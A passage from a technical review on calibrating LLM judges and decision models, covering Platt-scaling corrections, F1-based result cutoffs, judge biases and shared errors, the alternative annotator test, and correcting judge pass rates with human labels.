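The correction carried over to DL21, where it removed about half of the calibration error. The remaining ECE of 0.100 is still large, and high scores were still somewhat too high. After its own correction, the open decision model pplx-decider, with 27 billion parameters, did as well as Jev, with a Brier score of 0.144. Clef-flash, with 9 billion parameters, matched Jev on DL20 but did worse on DL21, with a Brier score of 0.172. Most of the remaining differences between the models came from discrimination, which Platt scaling cannot change.

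The 2019 correction had mixed results on the four collections from other domains, which include news articles and research on COVID-19. On average, it lowered Jev's log loss but made its Brier score and ECE worse. The Brier score improved on TREC-NEWS, barely improved on Robust04, and worsened on TREC-COVID and DBPedia-Entity. Log loss could still improve because the correction moves scores of 0 and 1 away from the extremes, where log loss penalizes errors most.

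The definition of relevance also changed. Zhuang and colleagues counted documents in these four collections as relevant from grade 1 upwards, but the correction had been fitted to relevance labels that started at grade 2. A correction that lowers probabilities to suit strict labels can easily lower them too far for lenient ones. This probably explains part of the failure, but the topics and documents changed too, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

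Changing the question had a similar effect on the raw probabilities. With a simpler question that offered only two levels of relevance, Jev's Brier score on DL21 was 0.322, compared with 0.213 for the assessors' question. With a separate correction fitted to each wording, the scores were 0.156 and 0.147. Six other wordings ended up within 0.006 of the assessors' question. Rewording therefore did little harm to the ranking, but a correction fitted to the old wording would no longer have been right for the new one.

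### Choosing where to cut a list of results

Zhuang and colleagues then used the probabilities to decide how many results to return, which a ranking alone does not determine. Each extra result takes up a reader's time, or space in the input of a language model that answers from the results.

Their rule estimates F1 from the model's own probabilities. If the document in position i has a probability p_i of being relevant, the expected number of relevant documents among the first k is the sum of their probabilities. The expected total is the sum over the whole list. Putting both into the formula for F1 gives

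estimated F1 at k = 2(p_1 + … + p_k) / (k + sum of all p_i),

and the rule returns the k with the highest value. Suppose five documents have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 2. Returning one gives 1.8/3 = 0.60, returning two gives 3/4 = 0.75, and returning three gives 3.6/5 = 0.72, so the rule returns two. Adding a document helps only if its probability is more than half of the current estimate. The third document's 0.3 is below half of 0.75.

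On the 53 DL21 queries, the ways of cutting Jev's list compared as follows.

| Cutoff | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| First 10 documents | 0.506 |
| First 20 documents | 0.544 |
| Estimated F1, raw probabilities | 0.618 |
| Probability threshold tuned on DL19 | 0.630 |
| Estimated F1, corrected probabilities | 0.638 |
| Best possible cut for each query | 0.778 |

The rule with corrected probabilities did as well as the tuned threshold and much better than a fixed list of ten. The fixed list is a weak baseline, though, because the rule returned 26 documents on average. Most of the gain came from adapting the length of the list to the query. The rule scored 0.618 even with the raw probabilities, which need no labels, and recalibration added only 0.020. The overconfident raw scores made the rule return slightly too many documents, 28.6 on average.

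The rule matched or beat the tuned threshold for five of the seven models tested. It did clearly worse for the older ranking model monoT5-3B, scoring 0.530 against 0.566. The rule used the DL19 labels to fit the correction, and the other method used them to choose the threshold, so the rule avoided threshold tuning without reducing the number of labels needed.

### Crash reports with rare events

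Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, used Jev to extract facts from Texas police officers' written narratives of car crashes. Jev answered 27 questions about each narrative, and 16 of them asked whether the text mentions something such as alcohol, an animal on the road or a vehicle defect. Three trained coders labelled 400 narratives without seeing Jev's answers. After the researchers removed disputed or unclear cases, 2,416 labels remained, each for one yes/no question about one narrative.

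Jev's average probability was 4.8%, and the true rate was 2.7%. Adding up the probabilities to estimate how many crashes involved each factor would therefore overcount by about 80%. The ECE was 0.023, so the average error of 2.3 percentage points was nearly as large as the true rate, even though this ECE was lower than the 0.028 for Jev's Choice questions on public datasets.

Rafe and Das fitted Platt scaling on half of the narratives and tested it on the other half, repeating this 50 times. It reduced the ECE from 0.0231 to 0.0069. On the full set, the relation between scores and outcomes had a slope of 1.63 and an intercept of −0.82 on the logit scale. These values map a score of 0.05 to 0.004, 0.5 to 0.31 and 0.9 to 0.94.

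At the top of the scale, this is the opposite of the search results, where scores above 0.9 were far too high. Applying one task's correction to the other would make Jev's high scores worse calibrated.

The researchers also fitted a separate correction for each question with at least 20 positive labels. Some of the results were:

| Narrative mentions | Base rate | Labels | Positive labels | ECE before | ECE after |
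|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit and run | 16.1% | 205 | 92 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Vehicle defect | 3.9% | 132 | 32 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Alcohol | 3.0% | 140 | 25 | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Animal | 1.9% | 129 | 23 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| Wrong-way driving | 1.0% | 183 | 21 | 0.046 | 0.010 |

Eleven of the 16 questions had enough positive labels for a correction of their own, and results improved on all of those except vehicle defects. Recalibration did not make Jev good at the questions it handled badly. For example, only 42% of the narratives it flagged for wrong-way driving mentioned it, and changing the cutoff did not help.

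Jev also overestimates the rate of events rarer than 1%. It rounds its probabilities to two decimals and never returned zero in 2.4 million yes/no answers, so its smallest value was 0.01. If the true rate is 0.2%, the average probability must be at least 1%, which is at least five times the true rate, however well Jev ranks the narratives. For mentions of pregnancy, narratives with the minimum score contributed 80% of the total probability. A correction fitted on labels can map 0.01 to a smaller value, but it can't distinguish between the narratives that share this score.

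Two general-purpose models answered the same questions and stated their confidence in writing. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate of the three models, with an F1 of 0.967 compared with Jev's 0.908, but it was the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.028, slightly worse than Jev's. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest F1, 0.885, and by far the best ECE, 0.003.

### Voice commands in 52 languages and dialects

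In a later audit, dated 3 December 2026, Brom and Weigang tested Jev on requests to a voice assistant, each with five possible intents. Jev was right on 94.7% of 1,000 requests in Portuguese and 96.2% in English, with an ECE of about 0.02 in both. TypeSafe writes that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 should occur 100% of the time. In Portuguese, Jev gave 728 answers a probability of 1.00, and 724 of them (99.45%) were right. These probabilities are rounded to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 up. The result is therefore consistent with good calibration, but an answer with a score of 1.00 can still be wrong.

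Brom and Weigang also tested Jev on the same requests in 51 other versions of the dataset, most of them in other languages. Jev's accuracy was between 0.3 and 9.4 percentage points lower than in English, but its ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so Jev's average confidence must have fallen roughly in line with its accuracy.

A cutoff chosen in English did not carry over nearly as well. The researchers set it so that at least 95% of the accepted answers would be right, but this held in only 8 of the 51 other versions. Jev is right more than 95% of the time in English even without a cutoff, so almost every answer passed the one they chose. Almost every answer also passed in Swahili and Welsh, where Jev makes many more mistakes. Typing errors lowered Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but the accepted answers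 also fell short of 95% accuracy in 9 of 12 tests with noisy text.

### Why calibration differed between tasks

Part of the difference in ECE comes from accuracy, because an overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate. (No confidence is higher than 1.) On the Portuguese voice commands, a model with Jev's accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 1 would have an ECE of only 0.053, so Jev's 0.02 is less impressive than it seems. On Emotion, where Jev was wrong 41.5% of the time, such a model would have an ECE of 0.415. Across the 22 Choice datasets of Deußer and colleagues, the rank correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.83.

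Base rates probably account for another part, since Jev overestimated "yes" mainly where "yes" was rare.

The search results need a further explanation, because Jev was overconfident at the top of the scale there. A passage on the right topic that doesn't answer the query counts as not relevant, and people may apply that rule more strictly than Jev does, even with the same written definitions. In the crash study, by contrast, the coders only had to decide what the text stated, and they agreed on 99% of cases. These audits differ in many ways at once, so they can't show how much each factor contributed.

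### How many labels recalibration needed

In the crash study, between about 130 and 200 labels per question were usually enough. Rafe and Das deliberately included many narratives with middling and high scores, then weighted the labels to represent the whole population. Only 1.9% of narratives mention an animal, so 129 random ones would contain two or three positive cases, too few to fit anything. Their sample of 129 contained 23, and a random sample would have needed about 1,200 labels to contain as many. In total, the labelling took each of the three coders about 3.4 hours.

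Having more labels does not make up for taking them from the wrong task. On the four collections from other domains, a few hundred of the user's own labels would probably have worked better than the 2,257 search pairs. A small sample may not be enough even when it comes from the same task. Tang and Zheng report that temperatures fitted on small pilot sets transferred unevenly to new items from the same workload.

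Rounding limits how much labels can help recalibrate Jev. On the voice commands, Jev gave exactly 1.00 to one option in about three quarters of its answers. In Portuguese, 724 of these answers were right and four were wrong, and no recalibration can separate them because they all have the same score.

With several thousand labels, a user can also train a model instead of correcting an existing one. Brom and Weigang found that Laya, an open-weight decision model, needed about 4,000 labelled Portuguese requests to match Jev's accuracy. When trained on 11,274, it was right on 97.3% of requests and had an ECE of 0.018 before any recalibration. Much of its advantage came from learning how common each intent was, which would stop helping if the mix of requests changed.

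## LLM judges compared with human raters

When an LLM judge grades an essay or compares two translations, there is usually no answer key. Researchers ask people to rate the same items and count the judge as right when it agrees with them. But people disagree with one another, so a judge's measured accuracy and calibration depend partly on how researchers combine several ratings into one label.

### What counts as the right rating

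For pass/fail verdicts, the label is usually a majority vote. Suppose 70% of all qualified raters would pass an essay, and a judge gives it a 0.70 chance of passing. That score is right if the label is the verdict of one randomly chosen rater, but too low if the label is the majority vote of three such raters.

| Label | Chance that the label is "pass" |
|---|---|
| One rater chosen at random | 0.70 |
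| Majority of three raters | 0.78 |
| Majority of nine raters | 0.90 |
| Majority of all raters | 1.00 |

Suppose an LLM judge gives an essay a 0.7 probability of passing, and each of three human raters independently has a 0.7 chance of passing it. The probability that all three pass it is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority vote is "pass" with probability 0.784. On many such essays, the judge would look calibrated against single ratings and underconfident against majority votes. Anyone using the score therefore has to decide whether it should predict the next reader's opinion or the opinion of most readers.

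For ratings on a scale, the label is often the mean. If one rater gives a reply 1 and another gives it 5, the mean is 3, which neither chose. Rounding the mean can also change how accurate a model appears. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, rounded mean ratings to the nearest level, with halves rounded up. On a set of learners' essays, 46.8% of the means lay exactly halfway between two levels. Compared with the resulting labels, one model's ratings were 0.46 levels too low on average. Rounding halves down would have made its average error 0.004 levels.

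A judge's accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a single human is. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) uses data from eight people who compared pairs of Chinese-to-English translations and could call a pair a tie. Each person agreed with the majority of the others on only 50% to 61% of the pairs, so a judge with 60% accuracy on this task does about as well as the best human rater.

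Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness, but some items have more than one defensible rating. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives the example of offensive language, which often only one annotator recognises, and that annotator is frequently from an under-represented group. Scoring against the majority label marks a judge wrong for agreeing with this person. If each rating comes with information about the rater, researchers can instead compare the judge with each group separately, as *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

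### Order, length and tone

Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, an early test of LLM judges, in 2023. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) summarises their results as showing that strong LLM judges agreed with humans nearly as often as humans agreed with each other, but that the judges' verdicts also depended on the order and length of the answers.

The order in which a judge sees two answers matters most when they are about equally good, because a judge that has to pick one then has little other basis for choosing. Dadkhahi and colleagues took 336 pairs of translations that human raters had called ties and showed each pair to Gemini 2.5 Flash in both orders. It picked the translation shown first 385 times and the one shown second 287 times, a difference of 14.6% of all verdicts. When the prompt allowed ties, the difference fell to 3.1%.

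Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight decision models and seven LLM judges on pairs of answers, one of which was known to be better. They made a change that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the answers, and measured the share of verdicts that changed. They then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again. They called a judge biased if the difference was clearly above 5 percentage points.

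| Change to the prompt | Biased decision models (of 8) | Biased LLM judges from 2026 (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 8 | 0 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 5 | 0 |
| Attribute the worse answer to a famous model | 3 | 0 |
| Pad the better answer | 3 | 5 |

Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts from the 2026 LLM judges, beyond the changes expected by chance, compared with 37 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. The figure was 8 for Jev and as high as 24 for other decision models, although every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Position bias, the best-known bias of LLM judges, is therefore mostly gone from current ones, but decision models still have it. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes the bias but takes twice as many calls.

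Length affects verdicts because padding can make an answer look either thorough or long-winded. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, whereas all five 2026 judges penalised it, even when the padded answer was better. In a test that padded only the worse answers, penalising padding would have looked like good judgment.

Emotional tone had the largest effect on decision models. When GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, in which case some of the changed verdicts were reasonable.

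Decision models with better calibration were not less biased, but their probabilities did help identify fragile verdicts. In most of the tests, 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. But an emotional tone or an invented citation in the better answer overturned even confident verdicts. For order, tone, citations and claims about what most people prefer, a typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts while its verdict stayed the same. These shifts affect anyone who uses the probability itself as a score.

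### Preference for related models

LLM judges may favour their own outputs and those of related models. One proposed explanation is familiarity, since a model gives high token probabilities to text like its own, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to these high probabilities. Models that share training data may also share standards for good answers. But a strong model's answers often deserve high scores, so a fair measurement of this bias has to control for answer quality.

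*Play Favorites* (2025) used such a control and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers higher. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. The bias was about as large as the 0.02 difference in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A bias of that size could reverse the order of two closely matched models but would hardly matter when comparing a strong model with a weak one.

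Some of the apparent self-preference may also come from a judge's inability to solve the problem. A judge that gets a maths problem wrong will often fail to see that its answer is wrong, and it might accept the same answer from any other model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using stand-in models of similar ability to the judge. This reduced measured self-preference by 99% on average on a set of maths problems, but on MMLU, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

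### Harsh scales and bunched scores

A judge can rank outputs well and still use the rating scale differently from people. On the learners' essays, human labels put 36.3% of the ratings at levels 4 and 5, while Jev and the three LLM judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested put at most 4.2% there. They matched the exact human level on 13% to 30% of the ratings, whereas a single human rater matched the other raters on 51%. This is probably because human raters follow conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how many small mistakes a level 5 essay may contain. Rao and Callison-Burch inferred this from the judges' errors and did not test it by adding the conventions to the prompt.

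When human raters give most items the same score, a judge can match them often without distinguishing good items from bad. In SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries, human experts gave the top score of 5 for factual consistency 89% of the time, so a judge that always returned 5 would match 89% of these ratings without identifying any faulty summaries. Most of the LLMs that Calderon and colleagues tested gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Mistral-7B concentrated its scores at 5, as the experts did, so it matched them most often on consistency, but across the whole dataset its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs. In Rao and Callison-Burch's sample from HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies, always choosing the same level matched 60.0% of the labels, more than Jev or any of the three LLM judges did.

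Small changes to the prompt can affect how often a judge uses the middle of a scale. Given three slightly different prompts for the same translations, Gemini 2.5 Flash declared ties 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6% of the time. Showing a judge a few rated examples often helps. In SummEval, including four examples in the prompt brought the distribution of the LLMs' scores closer to the experts'.

### Shared errors

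Using several judges would catch many mistakes if each judge made different ones. A decision model and an LLM judge might make different mistakes, since the first returns probabilities directly and the second reasons in text before it answers. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two kinds on 5,003 pairs, each an output and a criterion for judging it.

The pairs came from nine panels, which the researchers drew from seven public benchmarks with human ratings. Two panels used yes/no criteria to rate chemistry answers and a chatbot's replies about health. The other seven used mostly ordinal criteria, which are rated on ordered levels, and covered essays, dialogues, assistant replies and long answers to questions. The decision models were Jev and Perplexity's Decider, an open-weight model built on Qwen3.8-27B. The LLM judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from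 their makers' cheaper ranges. Every judge received the same criterion texts, without examples.

The decision models, Jev and the Decider, were each compared with three LLM judges on nine panels, for 27 comparisons per model. Jev was significantly more accurate than the LLM judge in four comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. In eight others the difference was reliably under 5 percentage points, and eleven were inconclusive. The Decider was ahead in eight and behind in five. The LLM judges cost between 29 and 325 times as much as Jev. The decision models are therefore plausible replacements for cheap LLM judges. However, the Decider's training data included labels from HelpSteer2, one of the panels on which it beat all three LLM judges.

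Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement on the ordinal panels with quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of the number of levels between the two ratings. The first two columns of figures are averages over Jev and the three LLM judges. The last column compares each human rater with the mean of the others.

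| Panel | Judge with judge | Judge with label | Rater with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Dialogue turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies about a topic (USR) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in character (USR) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

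On every panel, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, and this was still true when the Decider replaced Jev. This agreement alone doesn't prove that the judges share mistakes, because noisy labels would produce the same pattern even if all the judges were close to the truth. On four panels, the judges agreed with the labels better than a typical rater agreed with the other raters.

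Individual errors give stronger evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven ordinal panels, 84 in all, and checked the verdicts of the three LLM judges on the same pairs. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition would happen anyway, since judges that are all harsh often give the same low rating. The researchers therefore calculated how often each LLM judge gave that rating to other outputs with the same criterion and the same human label. At those rates, 50.3% of the verdicts would have repeated Jev's answer if the errors were otherwise independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%.

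Stronger judges did not change this. The share that repeated Jev's errors was 97.2% when the LLM judges reasoned at high effort and 94.8% with more expensive models from the same three companies.

But many of these "errors" may not be errors. On the six panels with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on pairs where the raters disagreed. When four judges contradict a narrow majority, they may have settled on another defensible rating. That can't explain the repeated errors on pairs where all raters agreed, but only ten of the 72 were on such pairs. The result therefore clearly shows that the judges depart from the labels in the same way, but it is weaker evidence that these departures are mistakes.

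In either case, a second judge's agreement is weak evidence that the first judge is right. Rao and Callison-Burch also took the median of the judges' ratings, which was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

### Why a second judge added little accuracy

A cascade uses a cheap judge for every item and sends the items with low confidence to a more expensive one. Suppose the cheap judge is Jev, the expensive one is an LLM judge, and each is right on 70% of items. Jev is right on 85% of the half where it is more confident and 55% of the other half. If the LLM judge's errors are unrelated to Jev's, it is right on 70% of each half, so a cascade that sends it the less confident half is right on (85% + 70%)/2 = 77.5% of items. But if the LLM judge makes its mistakes on the same items as Jev, it is also right on only 55% of the less confident half, and the cascade is right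 on 70%, the same as either judge alone.

The real judges were close to the second case. Rao and Callison-Burch used the recorded verdicts to calculate how cascades would have performed. Jev's confidence carried some information about its errors, with an AUC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones of between 0.57 and 0.70 on six of the seven ordinal panels, and 0.49 on the essays. But the LLM judges repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident, and a cascade keeps Jev's most confident verdicts. In the best cascade for each ordinal panel, Jev alone was right on at most 14 of the pairs it kept.

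In the main experiment, the cascades' largest gain over the best single judge was 2.0 points, on the chatbot replies about health. That figure is optimistic because the threshold was chosen on the same data used to measure the gain. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the largest gain was 1.5 points, and the cascades did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels. At high reasoning effort, the optimistic figure rose to 2.7 points, the largest gain for any cascade with Jev first and a cheap LLM judge second. Cascades that started with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points, partly because the Decider was already the best single judge on most panels.

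On seven of nine panels, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost. Escalation methods that guarantee a level of agreement with humans need labels as well as a second judge.

### How well judges detect their own mistakes

A judge with reliable confidence would at least show which verdicts a person should check. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (December 2025), Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues tried to estimate this confidence from the judge's activations, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent text. They recorded the activations at the last token of the judge's output and trained a linear function of them, called a linear probe, to predict whether the verdict was right. The training minimised the Brier score on verdicts with known answers.

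They compared the probe with the confidence the judge stated in words and with two measures of agreement across ten sampled verdicts. Self-consistency is the share of samples that match the judge's verdict, and majority voting takes the most common verdict and its share of the votes. They trained the probe on PPE, which contains pairs of answers with either an objectively correct choice or a human preference, but not on JudgeBench or RewardBench. The table gives the ECE for two of the judges, Llama 70B and then Qwen 32B.

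| Test data | Stated confidence | Self-consistency | Majority voting | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.131, 0.108 | 0.208, 0.145 | 0.202, 0.137 | 0.025, 0.028 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.121, 0.194 | 0.226, 0.083 | 0.223, 0.065 | 0.047, 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145, 0.107 | 0.243, 0.276 | 0.224, 0.198 | 0.077, 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.045, 0.027 | 0.052, 0.035 | 0.041, 0.035 | 0.067, 0.106 |

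The probe was much better calibrated on objective questions, and it needs only one verdict from the judge instead of ten. It also did well on JudgeBench, so it generalized beyond its training questions. On RewardBench it did worse than stated confidence. The judges are more accurate there, which makes overconfident methods look better calibrated, while the probe's estimates were too low. This resembles the base-rate problem of the office spam filter, because a probe trained where judges are often wrong will overestimate the error rate where they are usually right.

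The comparison favours the probe because it learned from thousands of labelled verdicts, while the other methods used no labels. With labels, even temperature scaling might have closed part of the gap. Probes also require access to activations, so users of closed models can't fit them.

Repeated ratings work with any model. A majority vote over several ratings discards much of the information in them, because nine votes to none and five to four give the same result. Dadkhahi and colleagues kept the counts. If a judge votes a times for answer A, b times for answer B and c times for a tie, they compute a margin

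s = ½ log((a + 1)/(b + 1))

and a measure of how common ties are, t = log((c + 1)/(n + 1)), where n is the total number of votes. The margin is 1.15 for nine to none and 0.09 for five to four. The probabilities of A, B and a tie are then proportional to e^(βs), e^(−βs) and e^(η + γt). The researchers fitted the three numbers β, η and γ on labelled examples, usually 50 to 100 of them.

With 12 ratings per item from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method raised accuracy on the Chinese-to-English translations from 53.9% for a majority vote to 60.7%. On a set of factual questions, it raised accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6%. The majority vote on those questions was more accurate with four ratings (45.0%) than with twelve. More ratings reduce random variation but not systematic errors, such as declaring too many or too few ties, which the fitted numbers can correct. On the translations, the method agreed with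 the human majority more often than seven of the eight human raters did. This comparison favored the judge because the method, unlike the human raters, was fitted to majority labels. Numbers fitted on translations usually worked less well on other kinds of questions, and vice versa.

Another approach is to predict a judge's reliability from the text it grades. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a model for each of ten LLM judges to predict whether its score would be close to a human expert's, using features such as length, readability and topic. For each item, they then averaged the scores of the judges predicted to be most reliable. Rankings of summaries and answers based on these averages agreed with the experts' rankings more closely than those from any single judge or fixed group of judges.

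### The alternative annotator test

Suppose a team has measured a judge's agreement with its raters. Is it good enough to replace one of them? Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to answer this with a yes or no. It requires at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all rated. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, measure how well that person agrees with the remaining annotators, and how well the LLM does.
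2. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM agrees with them at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Subtract a margin ε from the person's share, because LLM ratings are cheaper. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the LLM's share is significantly above the reduced share. If it is, the LLM "wins" against that annotator.
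5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In a simple example, three experts mark 100 summaries as pass or fail. They all agree on 55, and the LLM contradicts them on 20 of these. Each expert is the lone dissenter on 15 of the other 45, and the LLM sides with the majority on all 45. Compared with any one expert, the LLM agrees better with the other two experts on 15 summaries, worse on 20, and equally well on 65. Counting ties for both, the shares are 0.80 for the LLM and 0.85 for the expert.

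With the margin of 0.2 for experts, the LLM's 0.80 has to be significantly higher than 0.65. The t statistic is −2.53, which is significant even after the correction, so the LLM wins against all three experts and passes. With a margin of 0.1, it would fail, because 0.80 is not significantly higher than 0.75 with only 100 summaries.

The margin mattered as much in real data. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four LLMs on ten datasets. The LLMs passed in almost every case when the margin was above 0.3 and failed in almost every case when it was below 0.05. With the suggested margins, at least one LLM passed on nine of the datasets with at least one form of prompt. Results also differed between aspects of the same task. For photographs of skin lesions, the LLMs passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

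A pass supports using the LLM in place of one more annotator of the same kind, for the same task, at the chosen margin. It means little if the annotators are poor. Omar and colleagues developed a version of the test for datasets where different people rated different items. In their simulations, an LLM that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, where 0 is chance. They advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. Across 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed. On one image dataset that also had independent correct labels, 8 of the 9 set-ups that were at least as accurate as a human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

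An LLM can also pass without representing the range of human opinion. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always returns the majority vote gets the best possible result. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different views and found that an LLM that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated.

The test uses only verdicts, so a pass is no evidence that the judge's probabilities are calibrated. It also doesn't show that the judge's errors cancel out. In the summary example, all 20 of the LLM's errors could be good summaries that it rejected. The LLM would still pass the test, but the share of good summaries calculated from its verdicts would be 20 percentage points too low. Only a correction based on human labels could remove that error.

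## Correcting judge scores with a sample of human labels

A company choosing which of two models to release needs to know each model's average quality. An LLM judge can help estimate this even if it is wrong about many answers. The judge's raw pass rate is usually biased, though, because the good answers it fails and the bad answers it passes rarely cancel out. If people grade a sample of the same answers, the company can measure both kinds of error and correct the pass rate for them.

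### From a pass rate to the share of good outputs

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails. "Truly good" here means that the human graders call the output good. Write θ for the share of good outputs, q₁ for the sensitivity and q₀ for the specificity. The judge passes some good outputs and, by mistake, some bad ones, so

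pass rate = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 80% of a model's outputs. The share of good outputs is then 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. At that rate, 769 of 1,000 outputs are good. The judge passes 731 of those and 69 of the 231 bad ones, for a total of 800, which matches the 80% pass rate.

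The size and direction of the bias depend on the share of outputs that are good. If 20% were good, this judge would pass 43%, and if all were good, it would pass 95%. The two kinds of error cancel when about 86% of outputs are good, so the raw pass rate is too high below that point and too low above it. Raw pass rates also understate progress. When the share of good outputs rises by 10 percentage points, this judge's pass rate rises by only 6.5 points.

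### Comparing two systems

If the judge passes good outputs more often than bad ones, and has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems, the systems' raw pass rates are at least in the right order. But judges can pass one system's outputs more often than another's of the same quality, for instance because of their style or length.

| System | Truly good | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pass rate |
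|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69% |
| B | 65% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 76% |

System A is 5 points better than B, but the judge's pass rate is about 7 points higher for B. Judging more outputs would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

Correcting each pass rate with the judge's error rates for that system again gives 70% for A and 65% for B. Using A's error rates for both systems gives B a corrected pass rate of 80%, which widens its mistaken lead from 7 to 10 points. A shared correction subtracts the same number from both pass rates and divides both by the same number, so it can't change their order.

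If a judge's error rates are the same for every system, its pass/fail verdicts can rank the systems without human labels. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*. They also show that with three or more score levels, the judge's scores alone are generally not enough to rank the systems, even with unlimited data.

| | Scored 1, 2, 3 by the judge | Average | True shares if half of the 3s get a 2 | True average |
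|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 10%, 70%, 20% | 2.10 | 10%, 50%, 40% | 2.30 |
| System D | 25%, 45%, 30% | 2.05 | 25%, 15%, 60% | 2.35 |

C is better if the judge is always right, but D is better if the judge gives a 2 to half of the outputs that deserve a 3 and is otherwise right. In both cases the judge treats the two systems alike and gives the same scores, so the scores can't show which system is better. Vossler and colleagues suggest computing the ranking under a range of assumptions about the judge and reporting how much it changes. Human labels can show which system is better because they reveal how often the judge gives each score to outputs of each true level.

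### How precise the corrected estimate is

The company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels, so the corrected figure has a margin of error of its own. With n judged outputs, m₁ labelled good outputs and m₀ labelled bad ones, Lee and colleagues give its variance as approximately

[pass rate × (1 − pass rate)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

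The first term comes from the judged outputs, the second from the estimate of specificity, and the third from the estimate of sensitivity. The actual confidence interval also includes a slight adjustment to each rate to allow for small samples.

Suppose the company in the first example had the judge grade 10,000 outputs and people labeled a random 200 of them, finding about 154 good and 46 bad. The formula gives a 95% interval from about 71% to 83%. If the company ignored the judge's errors, it would report an interval from 79.2% to 80.8%, which doesn't contain the true value of 77%. In simulations with a similar judge, Lee and colleagues found that intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few levels of quality, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

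Having the judge grade more outputs would hardly help, because the first term contributes only about 4% of the variance here. The company could choose its labels better. Lee and colleagues show that, for an accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/pass rate − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)].

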